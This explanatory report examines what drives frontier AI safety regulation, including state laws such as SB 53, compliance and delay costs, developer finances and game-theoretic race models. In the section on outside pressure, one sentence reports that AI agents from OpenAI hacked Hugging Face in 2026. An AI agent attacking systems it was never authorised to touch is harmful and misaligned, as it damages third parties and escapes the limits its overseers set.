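# What Drives, and What Merely Permits, Frontier AI Safety Regulation

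## What does it mean for a condition to drive regulation rather than permit it?

Frontier AI safety regulation consists of laws and AI companies' own policies meant to keep the most capable general-purpose AI models from causing severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. Nearly all of these rules date from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In the same years, the companies grew rich and competed hard with one another, which makes it difficult to tell what caused the rules. Money and market conditions may have produced them, or may only have removed an obstacle to rules that accidents, voters and security fears produced.

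### The developers and the rules

Few companies have the computing resources, expertise and capital to build frontier AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, lists Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have pressed their views on regulators almost everywhere. Elon Musk's xAI also belongs to the group.

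US state laws use numerical thresholds to define which models and developers they regulate. California's SB 53, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The New York and Illinois laws use the same two thresholds, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three statutes, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

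The rules at issue come in four kinds, and they differ mainly in how much power they give to people outside the company.

- **Company policy.** A safety framework is a developer's published document saying which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. Nobody can force a company to follow a purely voluntary one. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 and gave it only to vetted organisations, CSIS noted that no authority could have compelled that decision. The accord that the heads of the leading developers signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary too, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported.
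- **Disclosure law.** SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and obey a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. The developer still chooses its own risk thresholds.
- **Mandatory independent audit.** An outside body reviews whether the developer follows its safety framework. Illinois became the first US state to require this when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The annual audits begin in 2028, and the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer.
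- **Power to block.** The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft package that led to the FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on how developers build models, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. Lawyers call such an override preemption. Under "floor preemption," the federal rule is a minimum and stricter state laws survive.

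### Drivers and permissive conditions

A driver is a condition that brings about a rule, so a change in the condition changes whether or when the rule appears. A permissive condition does not produce a rule by itself, but the rule would have been blocked without it.

The distinction comes from political scientists who study "critical junctures". Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, describe these as brief phases of institutional flux, between long periods of stability, when more dramatic change becomes possible. Soifer (2009), in the conference paper *What is a Critical Juncture?*, objected that scholars used the idea without working out its causal logic, and proposed separating two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do. Productive conditions, which correspond to drivers in this report, act within that looser setting and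 make one case turn out differently from another. On this account drivers need permissive conditions, so money may still have been important to a safety law that it only permitted.

The question "would it have happened without X?" cannot separate drivers from permissive conditions, because removing either may prevent the rule. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney ask two questions about the same event. To judge how necessary the event was, the analyst imagines it away, keeps everything else the same, and considers whether the outcome would still have followed. To judge how sufficient it was, the analyst keeps the event and changes the circumstances around it. If a small change, such as a different committee chair, would have stopped the law despite the event, the event was only weakly sufficient.

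Necessity and sufficiency both come in degrees, and one event can have some of each. García-Montoya and Mahoney count an event as critical only if it scores well above 50 percent on necessity or sufficiency and substantially above zero on both. The second requirement excludes trivial necessities. For example, AI law could not exist without electricity, but nobody would cite electricity to explain an AI law. The percentages are estimates about imagined cases, so they are more useful for keeping an argument rigorous than as measurements.

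Whether a condition drives regulation or merely permits it also depends on the setting. Falleti and Lynch (2009) argue that a cause contributes to an outcome only by interacting with its context. The same condition could therefore drive a rule in California and merely permit one in the EU.

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes more concretely how a push and an opening meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it as three separate streams of activity: problems that need attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, giving someone a brief chance to join the three. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone uses them. Because attention soon shifts, a workable solution usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent.

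In these terms, an AI accident can open a window, and a draft bill or a company's existing safety framework can supply the solution. A developer's wealth fits most naturally as part of what makes a solution workable, since legislators may hesitate to pass a rule that would bankrupt the companies it covers. But wealth also pays for lobbyists, who can keep a window from opening.

### Whether, when and what

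Howlett et al. (2016) point out that Kingdon's account focuses overwhelmingly on how issues reach the agenda and cannot simply be applied to later stages of policymaking. This limit bears directly on AI law. Adoption is a separate step, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines as selecting one idea from competing alternatives and formally enacting it.

Three outcomes therefore need separate explanations: whether a rule appears, when it appears, and what it requires. According to CSIS, for example, California legislators added a third-party evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Whatever got the bill passed was not enough to keep that requirement in it. Likewise, an accident might determine when a law passes, even if its contents come entirely from negotiation with the industry.

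### Four rival explanations

**Capacity to pay** is a developer's ability to meet the cost of safety rules out of its revenue or capital. That cost consists of compliance cost, which is the direct expense of staff, tests, documents and audits, and delay cost, which is the revenue or competitive position lost when a safety requirement slows training or release. Revenue covers compliance cost easily enough, but money cannot always recover a lead lost to a rival, so wealth should matter more for disclosure and audit rules than for a power to block.

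The $500 million threshold gives this explanation some initial support, and the California legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wished to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a threshold is only evidence about who should bear a duty, not about why legislators wanted the duty. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) gives a reason to expect the reverse. As an industry grows, it has more money, jobs and votes to offer politicians, and it can use them to stop regulation. Policymakers then have to learn what rules they need before the industry becomes strong enough to block them.

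**Competition between developers** could either drive regulation or hold it back. A company that slows down alone loses ground, while a common rule also slows its rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN. They may have wanted a common rule, but fear of the technology would explain their position equally well. Intense rivalry also makes delay more harmful to each company, which gives it a reason to resist regulation. Callander cites work with H. Li in which policymakers find it harder to get developers to reveal what they know about harms as competition increases. If that is right, competition can hold back regulation by keeping the evidence for it private.

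Some people suspect that leading developers support rules because the rules serve their interests as incumbents. One version of this, which economists call raising rivals' costs, is that a company supports a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself. The broader charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests at the public's expense. Callander argues that the first companies in a market are also the first to acquire political influence, and that they can lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach over a newcomer's.

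Both this explanation and competition predict support from developers, so that support does not distinguish them, but the distribution of the burden does. A rule that restrains a race should make the leaders give up something they would not have given up alone, whereas a rule that serves incumbents should burden them little and their challengers considerably. The exemption for companies under $500 million in revenue fits poorly with an attempt to hold back start-ups, although the rule still applies to large rivals.

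**Pressure from outside the industry** comes from incidents, voters and national security officials. After AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed bills, some of them citing the attack. In a November exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Security concerns about Mythos's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House, which had opposed AI regulation, to consider government review of models before release. The executive order that followed in June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme, so these concerns explain the timing of the White House's action better than its content.

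If each explanation were the main driver, the rules should follow these patterns:

| Explanation | Whether a rule appears | When | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to pay | Where developers have ample revenue or capital | Soon after revenue or funding rises | Duties that grow with a company's resources |
| Competition | Where developers fear that less careful rivals will undercut them; not where delay cost dominates | As rivalry intensifies | The same duties for all close rivals |
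| Incumbent interest | Where leading developers back it | Once leaders have political influence and challengers threaten them | What leaders already do, at greater cost to challengers |
| Outside pressure | Where alarm is strong, even against industry opposition | Soon after an incident, election or security scare | Measures aimed at the harm that caused the alarm |

### Three tests

If the outcome varies while the condition stays the same, something else accounts for the variation. Illinois requires an audit and California and New York do not, yet the three laws cover essentially the same companies, with the same revenue. Capacity to pay therefore cannot explain the difference. It might still help explain what the three laws share, which this comparison does not test.

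**Does the condition change before the outcome does?** García-Montoya and Mahoney make this order part of their definition of a cause. The November 2026 exit poll cannot explain a California law signed in September 2025, though the concern it recorded may be older than the poll. The stages of a law also have different dates. The sponsor of SB 53 introduced it on 7 January 2025, and the governor signed it on 29 September. An event that June could have altered the text or saved the bill, but it could not have prompted the introduction. Legislators may also act on revenue they foresee, in which case the forecast is the condition whose date matters.

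Would the condition alone have been enough to produce the rule, in ordinary political circumstances and without the other three explanations at work? The best evidence is a real place or year in which only that condition was present. Where no such case exists, the analyst has to imagine the smallest change that would have stopped the rule.

A condition that fails these tests may be permissive or irrelevant. Calling it permissive also requires showing that the rule would have been blocked without it.

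### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer has revenue of $8 billion a year for four years, and an independent audit would cost it $20 million, or 0.25% of a year's revenue. A legislator introduces an audit bill in the first year, but it dies in committee. Nothing happens in the second or third year. In March of the fourth year, one of the developer's models shuts down a hospital network's computers for two days. Legislators revive the bill and pass it in August.

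Revenue stayed level while the outcome changed from no rule to a rule, so the accident can explain the change but revenue cannot. Timing is weaker evidence, because both conditions came before the law, revenue by more than three years and the accident by five months. Still, anyone who thinks revenue drove the law has to explain the long delay. Three years of high revenue without a rule also show that revenue was not enough by itself.

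We can test whether the accident was enough to produce the law by imagining the same accident at a developer with $30 million in revenue, two-thirds of which would go to the audit. If legislators would have dropped the bill, the actual developer's ability to pay was a permissive condition. The accident is still the driver, because a driver in Soifer's sense works within permissive conditions and need not succeed without them. If legislators would have passed the bill and let the smaller company fail, the actual developer's wealth was irrelevant to the law. If they would have settled for a cheap disclosure duty instead, wealth affected what the law required but not whether there was one.

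The accident does not explain why the law requires an audit instead of creating a power to block releases. The audit bill was already in Kingdon's policy stream before the accident, and its contents depended on who drafted it in the first year and whom they consulted.

If revenue instead stayed at $1 billion until February of the fourth year, then jumped to $8 billion one month before the accident, both conditions would change shortly before the law, and neither the variation test nor the timing test could separate them. The analyst would have to look for another state or country where a developer became just as rich but no accident occurred.

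## What do frontier safety rules cost, and can developers pay?

Most published estimates for frontier safety rules imply a direct cost of about $1.5 million or less per developer, either for each model or for each year. The largest developers can easily pay that. But these estimates cover only the cost of compliance. The cost of delaying a release can be many times larger and grows with a developer's revenue, so a rule that causes delays may still be expensive for even the richest developers.

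### Where the costs come from

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines outside reviews of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which is close to what Illinois now requires. The developer pays the reviewer's fees. Its staff also spend time on the review: managers negotiate the terms, employees sit for interviews and lawyers control access to confidential documents. Fees rise with the hours worked, so a company whose records are scattered across many teams pays more. Other costs stay the same however narrow the review is, which is why Homewood and colleagues warn that smaller AI companies may find a review too expensive.

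A review can also cause delay, depending on what happens after a bad result. The developer can carry on as before, hold back certain actions until it has fixed the most important failures, or hold them back until it complies in every area. The cheapest package Homewood and colleagues propose involves no delay, and even the most demanding one requires delay only for failures in key areas.

Complying companies pay roughly the same to set up a quality management system whether their models are large or small. But testing costs more for a more capable model because there is more to test.

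### The Future Society's estimate from 2023

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the nonprofit The Future Society, gives a detailed estimate of the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposed duties for general-purpose models and the strictest version then under negotiation. The final Act contains different duties, and nobody had trained a model with 10^26 operations when the analysis was published, so the estimate is now mainly useful for its method.

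For a model at 10^26, the current threshold in US state laws, the calculation runs as follows:

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Five extra staff for 5.33 months: three at €200,000 a year and two researchers at €424,906 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | Three months, with 30 expert days at $3,000, the equivalent of 1.5 supporting staff and €30,000 in other fees; 1.9 evaluations on average | €410,201 |
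| Documentation and quality management | The same for every model | €360,000 |
| **Total** | | **€1,414,243** |

The internal team would need three months for a model at 10^24, and The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in computing lengthens the work by a third. The figure of 1.9 outside evaluations is an average, based on the assumption that a model at 10^26 has a 90% chance of failing the first and always passes the second.

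The Future Society estimated the total investment in such a model at about €1.99 billion, so compliance would add 0.07%. At 10^24, compliance would add 1.34%, or about €824,000 on an investment of about €61 million. The larger model requires about 33 times the investment of the smaller one, but its compliance cost is only roughly 70% higher. Most of the compliance cost is therefore fixed, or nearly so, and it is largest relative to investment for the smallest models that a rule covers.

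The published percentage looks smaller because some 97% of its denominator, €1.99 billion, is the purchase price of chips and other hardware, which a developer can use again for later models. The Future Society defended including the hardware on the ground that raising the capital is the real obstacle to building a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training at 10^26 operations at around $100 million. The compliance cost, about $1.5 million at the exchange rate of the time, is 1.5% of that, which is some twenty times the published share but still small.

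According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and projections for late 2027 reach $1 billion to $3 billion per model. If compliance costs grow as slowly as The Future Society assumed, they will keep shrinking as a share of the total cost.

The estimate has larger gaps than its denominator:

- **Existing safety work.** The Future Society left out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, because the leading companies already did it. This is reasonable for measuring what the law adds to their costs. A company that did no such testing would have to pay for it as well.
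- **Security.** Article 28b required cybersecurity throughout a model's life, but the calculation has no line for it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no company then reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A rule that demanded the higher levels could cost far more than five extra staff.
- **Repairs.** The developer pays for the second evaluation, but the calculation includes nothing for fixing whatever made the model fail the first.
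- **Delay.** The calculation covers salaries during months of evaluation but no revenue lost while the model waits.

The Future Society also used its result to argue for stricter rules, but several of its assumptions raise its cost estimate. It used San Francisco salaries, which it said were two to three times European ones, and the highest researcher's salary it could find.

### Estimates since 2023

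More thorough audits cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit, and at each level the auditor verifies more directly and takes less on trust. The aim is to eventually rule out deception as well as error. According to the paper, automation will probably remove only some of these costs. Even a costly audit would be a small expense for the companies that the state laws cover. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of that revenue on it.

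The Illinois audit is probably one of the cheaper requirements. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls it "relatively modest" because the auditor does not judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. Nobody has paid for one of these audits yet, since they begin only in 2028.

Official estimates for the state laws can mislead because legislatures often count the cost to government. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that SB 53 would cost the state's Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight positions and outside consultants. These figures are for an earlier version of the bill and exclude developers' costs.

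New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, makes large frontier developers pay a share of what the state's financial regulator spends administering their disclosure statements, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If the regulator spent $2 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000, a little less than The Future Society's figure for outside evaluation of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

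Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to file quarterly reports on advanced models and large computing clusters. It estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total, across zero to 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each. With five companies it would be 1,000 each, so the estimate per company depends heavily on how many the rule covers. Business groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low.

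*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and add up to 17% to development costs. That percentage is more than 200 times The Future Society's figure for a model at 10^26, but the euro amounts are much closer. A cost of €400,000 would be only 0.02% of a €1.99 billion investment. The percentage is high for systems that are cheap to build, so it is of little use for judging the burden on frontier models.

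### Higher estimates and their methods

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a company would need to comply. For risk assessments under California's privacy rules, the official estimate was 120 hours in the first year. The estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours, and those from ChatGPT from 90 to 250. Rinehart concluded that official estimates were probably too low.

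The Commerce Department's reporting rule is the part of that exercise closest to frontier safety law. Claude's estimate was 1,140 hours, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280, compared with the official 333. Because the three estimates differ by a factor of four, they do not establish much about which figure is right. None of them measures what a company did, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Official figures can also be wrong. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which found an official estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million.

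In *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (2025), Rinehart ran a similar test on New York's RAISE Act. The models estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year afterwards. At $150 to $250 an hour, a range that one of the models used for a different bill, the first year would cost about $160,000 to $700,000. Even the top of that range is less than half of The Future Society's total for a model at 10^26. New York has amended the law since these estimates were made.

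The alarming totals in the same article are for another bill, California's AB 1018, which concerns automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Most projections for that bill fell between $2 million and $6 million per company over ten years. Rinehart reached a total in the low trillions for the economy by multiplying the cost per company by a very large number of businesses, and he acknowledged that the result was bound to be too high. For a law that covers a handful of frontier developers, the cost per company would be multiplied by a far smaller number.

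The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The calculation has two parts:

1. **Cheaper contractors, $39 billion.** CCIA assumes that AI makes a worker 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise AI use among federal contractors by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain, which CCIA applies to $1.3 trillion of professional services over ten years.
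2. **More tax revenue, $561 billion.** The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. CCIA takes 17.3% of the extra GDP as tax and adds up the years from 2026.

The second part accounts for nearly all of the total, and it counts AI's entire projected contribution to growth as a benefit of preemption. That would be right only if state laws would wipe out the entire gain if Congress did nothing. If they reduced it by a tenth, the same method would give about $56 billion. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, reached a total of up to $269 billion in another version of the argument, which shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the estimate is CCIA's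 own, not an independent one.

CCIA's estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, including 131 enacted in 2025, so it doesn't measure what the frontier laws cost. Neither do the figures that Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites, 40,000 lost jobs and $7 billion in lost output, which are for a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If ten frontier developers each spent $5 million a year on compliance, the total over ten years would be $500 million, less than a thousandth of CCIA's total.

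CCIA's point about duplication is reasonable, since a company that must meet different rules in many states pays for the same work several times. The frontier laws have so far limited this by copying one another. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes changes that brought the New York law closer to California's, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Connecticut's 2026 law uses the same two thresholds for its whistleblower protections. But Illinois has added the audit, and other states could add more requirements. The latest plan for the FRONTIER Act would not prevent that. Broadband Breakfast reports that a summary released in November 2026 by the bill's co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, adopts floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

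### What a delay costs

A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, which nearly equals the compliance cost The Future Society calculated for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Delaying a new model would not stop all of that revenue, because customers would keep paying for older models.

Suppose a new model would raise this developer's revenue by 20%, or $100 million a year. Each day of delay would then cost about $274,000, so five and a half days would cost as much as the $1.5 million of compliance work. The Future Society assumed an average of 1.9 outside evaluations lasting three months each, or 5.7 months in total. If the developer could not release the model during that time, it would lose about $47 million in revenue, about 30 times the compliance cost.

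That is a rough upper estimate for a model of this value, because evaluation can overlap with the last stages of development and the developer saves the cost of running the model while it waits. But the loss could be greater if customers move to a competitor in the meantime and stay there.

As a developer's revenue grows, disclosure and audits become easier to afford, but delaying a release costs more. Anthropic had about $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $185 million a day, so it earned $1.5 million in about 12 minutes. Again assuming that a new model adds 20% to revenue, a 30-day delay would cost it $1.1 billion. Growth has therefore not made it any easier for Anthropic to accept a rule that blocks releases.

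The state laws impose mainly compliance costs. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on a new model when it releases the model, and Illinois requires an audit every year rather than before each release. SB 53 can still delay a release if the developer has promised in its own safety framework to hold back a dangerous model, because the law makes that promise legally binding. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for any company bound this way, so paying the fine would often be cheaper than delaying the release.

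### What developers earn

Anthropic's IPO filing shows how quickly ability to pay can change. The figures below come from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, except 2024 revenue, which is calculated from the growth rate reported for 2025. The last column assumes one model at 10^26 in each period, at The Future Society's price.

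| Period | Anthropic's revenue | $1.5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 3.7% |
| 2024 | about $386 million | 0.4% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 0.03% |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | 0.005% |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge that used no cash. It recorded the charge because notes that convert into its shares had risen in value. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. At the end of June, Anthropic held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

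Anthropic's ability to absorb a long delay is less certain. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing, and Understanding AI calculates that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover them. These obligations give it a strong reason to keep releasing models on time, however much cash it holds.

These accounts list computing costs separately but not the cost of safety work, so they do not show how much Anthropic already spends on the testing and documents that the laws require. The groups that sponsored SB 53 argued that it would add little, describing its requirements as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). As advocates, they had an interest in making the burden sound light, but The Future Society also treated much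 of the safety work as existing practice, based on its interviews with companies.

### Thresholds as a measure of ability to pay

Lawmakers built ability to pay into the state laws through two thresholds. The $500 million revenue threshold measures it directly. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation is not exempt just because it earns little itself. The computing threshold is an indirect measure, since a developer that can spend around $100 million on training can probably afford an audit.

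Belfield explains that governments also use computing power as a stand-in for a model's capabilities and risks, which they often cannot observe until after training. He adds that an organisation's ability to withstand scrutiny probably rises with its resources, so governments can use the same measure to identify both the models that may be dangerous and the companies that can pay.

That overlap will weaken as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. Some of their developers may be fairly small, and those will avoid the full requirements mainly because their revenue is below the threshold. California already requires less of developers above the computing threshold but below $500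 million in revenue, who only have to publish a shorter report on each model and report serious incidents.

If capacity to pay shaped these laws, duties should grow with a company's resources. They increase only once, so a developer with $600 million in revenue must meet the same framework, reporting and audit requirements as one with $60 billion.

SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier safety bill, also gives reason to doubt that affordability was a driver. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it too covered only well-funded developers. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

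SB 53 lost its audit requirement even as it was narrowed to companies better able to pay for audits. The version that passed the Assembly's privacy committee 10 to 0 in the summer of 2025 applied to developers with more than $100 million in revenue and required independent audits from 2030. In September, the bill's supporters raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and dropped the audits, both "to address opposition concerns" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A $1 million audit, for example, would have taken 1% of revenue from a developer at the old threshold and 0.2% from one at the new threshold. If affordability had decided the matter, the higher threshold should have made the audits easier to keep.

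The revenue threshold therefore looks like a design choice that addressed one objection, that the law would hurt small companies. It may also have been a permissive condition, if the Assembly or the governor would have rejected a bill that covered developers with less revenue. The committee's 10 to 0 vote is evidence against this, because its members had accepted the lower threshold. But the bill still needed approval from the full Assembly and from a governor who had vetoed its predecessor.

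The timing doesn't fit either. Google and Meta had revenue far above $500 million for more than a decade before any state regulated frontier models. Anthropic supported SB 53 even though its revenue was still below that threshold in 2024, the last full year before Newsom signed the bill. It published its first safety framework in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million and it depended on investors' money.

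## Does competition make developers want regulation or resist it?

Competition can make developers both want regulation and resist it. It can stop a developer from paying for safety when its rivals don't, and also give it a reason to support a law that makes everyone pay. Economists study such situations with games, simplified models in which each party's result depends on what the others choose.

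### A game with two developers

Two developers split a market worth 100 equally. Each chooses whether to take safety measures that cost 10. A developer that skips them reaches customers sooner and takes 20 from a rival that does not skip. Each developer that skips also causes accidents that cost both developers 12.5, perhaps because customers lose trust in AI products generally.

| | B takes safety measures | B skips them |
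|---|---|---|
| **A takes safety measures** | A 40, B 40 | A 7.5, B 57.5 |
| **A skips them** | A 57.5, B 7.5 | A 25, B 25 |

If only A skips safety, A earns 70 and loses 12.5 to accidents, which leaves 57.5. B earns 30, pays 10 for safety and loses 12.5 to accidents, which leaves 7.5.

Skipping makes a developer 17.5 better off whatever its rival does. It gains 20 in revenue if the rival doesn't skip, or avoids losing 20 if the rival does, and it saves 10 on safety, while its own accidents cost it 12.5. Both therefore skip and end up with 25 each, although each would have 40 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A binding rule would leave each developer 15 better off, so both want one, even though neither will do what it requires on its own. The rule needs enforcement, because a developer will obey only if it expects a violation to cost more than 17.5.

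Changing the numbers shows which conditions matter:

| Change | Gain from skipping | Gain to each from a binding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 15 | Both skip, but want the rule |
| Each developer has 1,000 more in cash | 17.5 | 15 | Both skip, but want the rule |
| Safety costs 30 | 37.5 | −5 | Both skip and oppose the rule |
| Skipping wins no market share | −2.5 | 0 | Both take safety measures voluntarily |
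| The market is worth 1,000 and a skipper takes 200 | 197.5 | 15 | Both skip, but want the rule |

Extra cash doesn't affect a developer's choice because the developer keeps it either way. The developers oppose the rule once safety costs more than 25, because the rule saves each of them two accident losses of 12.5. If skipping the safety measures wins no customers, it saves a developer 10 but costs it 12.5, so even a selfish developer takes the measures.

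Whether developers want a rule therefore depends on the cost of safety, and whether they need one depends on the market share at stake. A developer's wealth matters only if, without it, the developer could not pay the 10. In the last row, a larger market makes skipping safety far more tempting without making the rule less attractive. Growth could then increase the need for regulation, which is different from making developers rich enough to accept it.

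A developer that delays a release alone loses customers to its rivals and earns the new model's revenue later. A rule requiring every developer to delay prevents only the first loss. If the delay cost each developer 10% of a market worth 1,000, or 100, both would oppose the rule unless accidents had also become much more expensive. Developers should therefore agree more readily on audits than on long delays.

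The game also assumes that both developers expect the same accident losses. If one expects to lose only 4 from each skipper's accidents, it expects the rule to save it 8 and cost it 10, so it objects. Two equally rich companies can therefore disagree about a law simply because they disagree about the danger. The game leaves out harm to the public, so a rule that both developers oppose could still be worth having, but the demand for it would have to come from outside the industry.

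The developers also play only once. In a repeated game, each could take safety measures for as long as the other does. A developer that broke this arrangement would gain 17.5 immediately and lose 15 in every later round, so it does better by keeping to the arrangement if it values a payoff in the next round at more than about 54% of the same payoff now. The arrangement works only if each developer can see what the other has done, and it fails if either believes that the next model will decide the race permanently.

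### A race with one winner

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race of that final kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team builds the AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity", a number that measures how much it minds losing.

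When the teams know one another's skill, the runner-up can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety further. It will do so if the leader's safety level exceeds the lead divided by the enmity, so the leader goes no higher than that. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

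Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that it also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Their model explains why teams might cut safety that they would prefer to keep. But it includes no regulator or agreements, and teams profit only by winning, so it cannot show which law they would support.

### When safety wins customers

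Companies do not always gain market share by skipping safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the firms can reduce such errors by collecting more data for safety training.

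Competition leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Suppose five firms sell moderately similar products, the provider contributes little, and doubling the safety data halves accident costs. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each firm collects about 53% more safety data than would maximise total profit.

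More competition does not always increase safety, though, because adding firms reduces each one's profit and therefore its return on safety spending. The provider, whose position is closest to a frontier developer's, may also spend too little because it cannot charge its customers for the full value of a safer model. A moderate safety standard for the provider can raise the industry's total profit, but the provider loses because it had already chosen the spending level that earned it the most. Its customers therefore have more reason than the provider to support such a standard.

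Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more data can reduce. The result does not carry over easily to frontier safety laws, which address mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also studies a supply chain, but with one model creator and, in the simplest version, one specialist that adapts the model for a particular use. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. The creator acts first, so it can leave safety work to the specialist.

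In one example that fits their equations, each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which the companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the number of units of safety it adds.

| Rule | Safety added by creator | Safety added by specialist | Total safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist's product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
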